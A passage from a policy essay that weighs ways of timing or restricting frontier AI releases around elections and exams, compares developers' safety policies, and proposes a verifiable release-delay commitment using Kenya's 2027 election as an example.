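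The closures would also bunch releases together. At Anthropic and OpenAI's recent combined pace, two or three models could be waiting by 28 June. The companies would then have two weeks to release them before the block for Kenya's election began. Kenyan officials could face several new models at once, about six weeks before polling day.

Planning for one country is much easier. A developer that considered only France would have 44 weeks left for releases, and a model ready on a random Monday would wait about four days on average. If the developer applied each country's dates only in that country, it would lose 46 of the 520 country-weeks, or 9%, compared with 320, or 62%, under the worldwide hold.

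If the worry is one feature, such as copying a real person's voice, which matters more to elections than to exams, the developer could switch it off only in the country about to vote. That would affect 20 country-weeks, or 4%, and leave the rest of the model available. It would also cover the developer's older voice tools, which a hold on new releases doesn't affect. For South Korea's exam, a freeze on photo questions like China's would last only one day.

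Freezing a feature by location works well for exams because the people taking them are in the country, but it works badly for elections because someone abroad can fake a French candidate's voice as easily as someone in Paris. A feature freeze for elections should therefore depend on what the user asks for. OpenAI did something similar in October 2026, when it began producing cartoons instead of realistic pictures in response to requests for images that depict election interference or might discourage voting (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026).

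Even this calendar would miss some dates. A new French president could dissolve the National Assembly, and the constitution allows the resulting election as soon as 20 days later, so a four-week block would have to begin before anyone announced the vote. Blocking releases during exam week would also come too late to protect the months of practice before a supervised exam.

### Comparing the tools

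Developers have several alternatives to moving a launch, and they can combine them. For example, a company could give an exam board three months' notice, release the model as planned and switch off photo questions during the exam.

| Tool | Harm it could reduce | Institution it suits | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the date | Misuse just before a fixed deadline | An election office, or a university with take-home exams | Users everywhere wait | A rival's model is available, or the new date clashes with another deadline |
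| Notice to institutions | Harm that preparation can prevent | Exam boards and rule-making committees | Rivals may learn the developer's plans | Nobody acts, or the finished model differs from the forecast |
| Early access | Attacks on flaws that defenders could fix first | Software companies with enough engineers | Everyone else waits with less protection | Recipients lack staff, someone leaks the model, or the developer favours large customers |
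| Regional or age limits | Cheating by local students or misuse by children | Schools | Some people lose access because of where they live or how old they are | Users disguise their location or borrow an adult's account |
| Feature freeze | Misuse of one function at a known time | National exam boards and election offices | Legitimate users lose the function for hours or weeks | Users switch to another service or an open-weight model |
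| Slower growth in users | Errors and casual misuse that increase with use | Courts and schools that can correct early problems | People remain on a waiting list | A few determined users get in early and cause most of the harm |

Advance notice burdens users the least of these options, and it may be the only one that helps a committee with a two-year rule-making process. Early access suits work that the model can speed up, such as finding software flaws. An election office might learn more from a short briefing and a list of tested weaknesses than from an early-access account that its staff have no time to use.

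Age limits are of limited use in education because they could protect a 15-year-old's homework but wouldn't cover university students, who are adults. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, lists Study Hours and Quiet Hours among the protections in ChatGPT for Teens, but doesn't connect either to exam dates or new releases.

### What developers' policies promise

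The main safety policies make releases depend on a developer's own safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a model with dangerous biological, chemical or hacking abilities. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Exam cheating and most election misinformation fall far below that threshold, and the framework leaves persuasion to other policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

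Lehane promises that OpenAI will slow or stop deployment of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. He mentions the defender's window but doesn't say which defenders must be ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. For the most serious biological and chemical threats, Anthropic also promises to give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. This could help institutions prepare, but release doesn't depend on whether they have acted on the advice.

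The risks Google DeepMind tracks come closer to covering elections. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes two main changes in the April 2026 version, earlier assessment of some risks and higher security standards, neither of which is a rule about election or exam dates.

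The companies' election policies don't set release dates either. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests before each launch and banners that direct voters to reliable information. Before launching Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested whether models could run influence campaigns by themselves. The models refused nearly every task with their safeguards on, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half with safeguards removed. Election officials could use such results as early notice, but Anthropic doesn't delay launches until they respond.

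OpenAI has offered voting-system manufacturers and state election authorities free special access to models for cyber defence. This helps specific kinds of institution, but it concerns the security of voting systems, not false messages to voters. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compares the companies' plans for information, labels, misuse, political bias and cybersecurity, and lists no pause in releases before polling day. None of the three companies seems to have published a commitment to schedule the release of a frontier model around school exams either.

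### A commitment outsiders could check

A useful commitment to delay a release would name the institution that needs time, define how to measure its readiness, set a date by which the delay must end, and require a published result. Without a named institution, a developer can cite whichever partner finished first as evidence of readiness. A measure gives people a goal to work toward during the delay, and an end date stops a slow institution or a commercial dispute from holding up everyone else. Publishing the result lets others learn whether the delay helped.

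For Kenya's election, a developer could make the following promise:

- **Institution:** Kenya's electoral commission gets access to the new model on 1 May 2027.
- **Readiness:** an independent group asks the model 200 questions about voting in English and Swahili, and the commission has a tested way to send corrections to voters. The model must answer at least 98% of the questions correctly or direct the user to the commission.
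- **Latest end date:** the developer can release the model in Kenya once both conditions are met, and the hold ends on 30 June in any case. If the model fails the test, it must send all voting questions to the commission until after the election.
- **Result:** by 10 September, the developer publishes the test scores, the release date and the number of known wrong answers about voting.

The numbers are only an example, and the commission might prefer to wait until after 10 August. But a newspaper could check whether the company kept its promise. The developer also has work to do in the test, so it can't simply blame officials for being unprepared. If the commission has no staff to take part, the published result would show that, and the next election plan could start with money for staff instead of another preview.

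The US order from June meets part of this standard. CIO Dive reports that agencies will set the criteria for powerful models and then request up to 30 days of access, along with early access for selected infrastructure operators. This limits how long the hold can last, but the criteria concern the model's capabilities, so the 30 days can end before any operator has fixed anything. Anthropic's current pause on new frontier releases, by contrast, has a stated condition but no latest end date.
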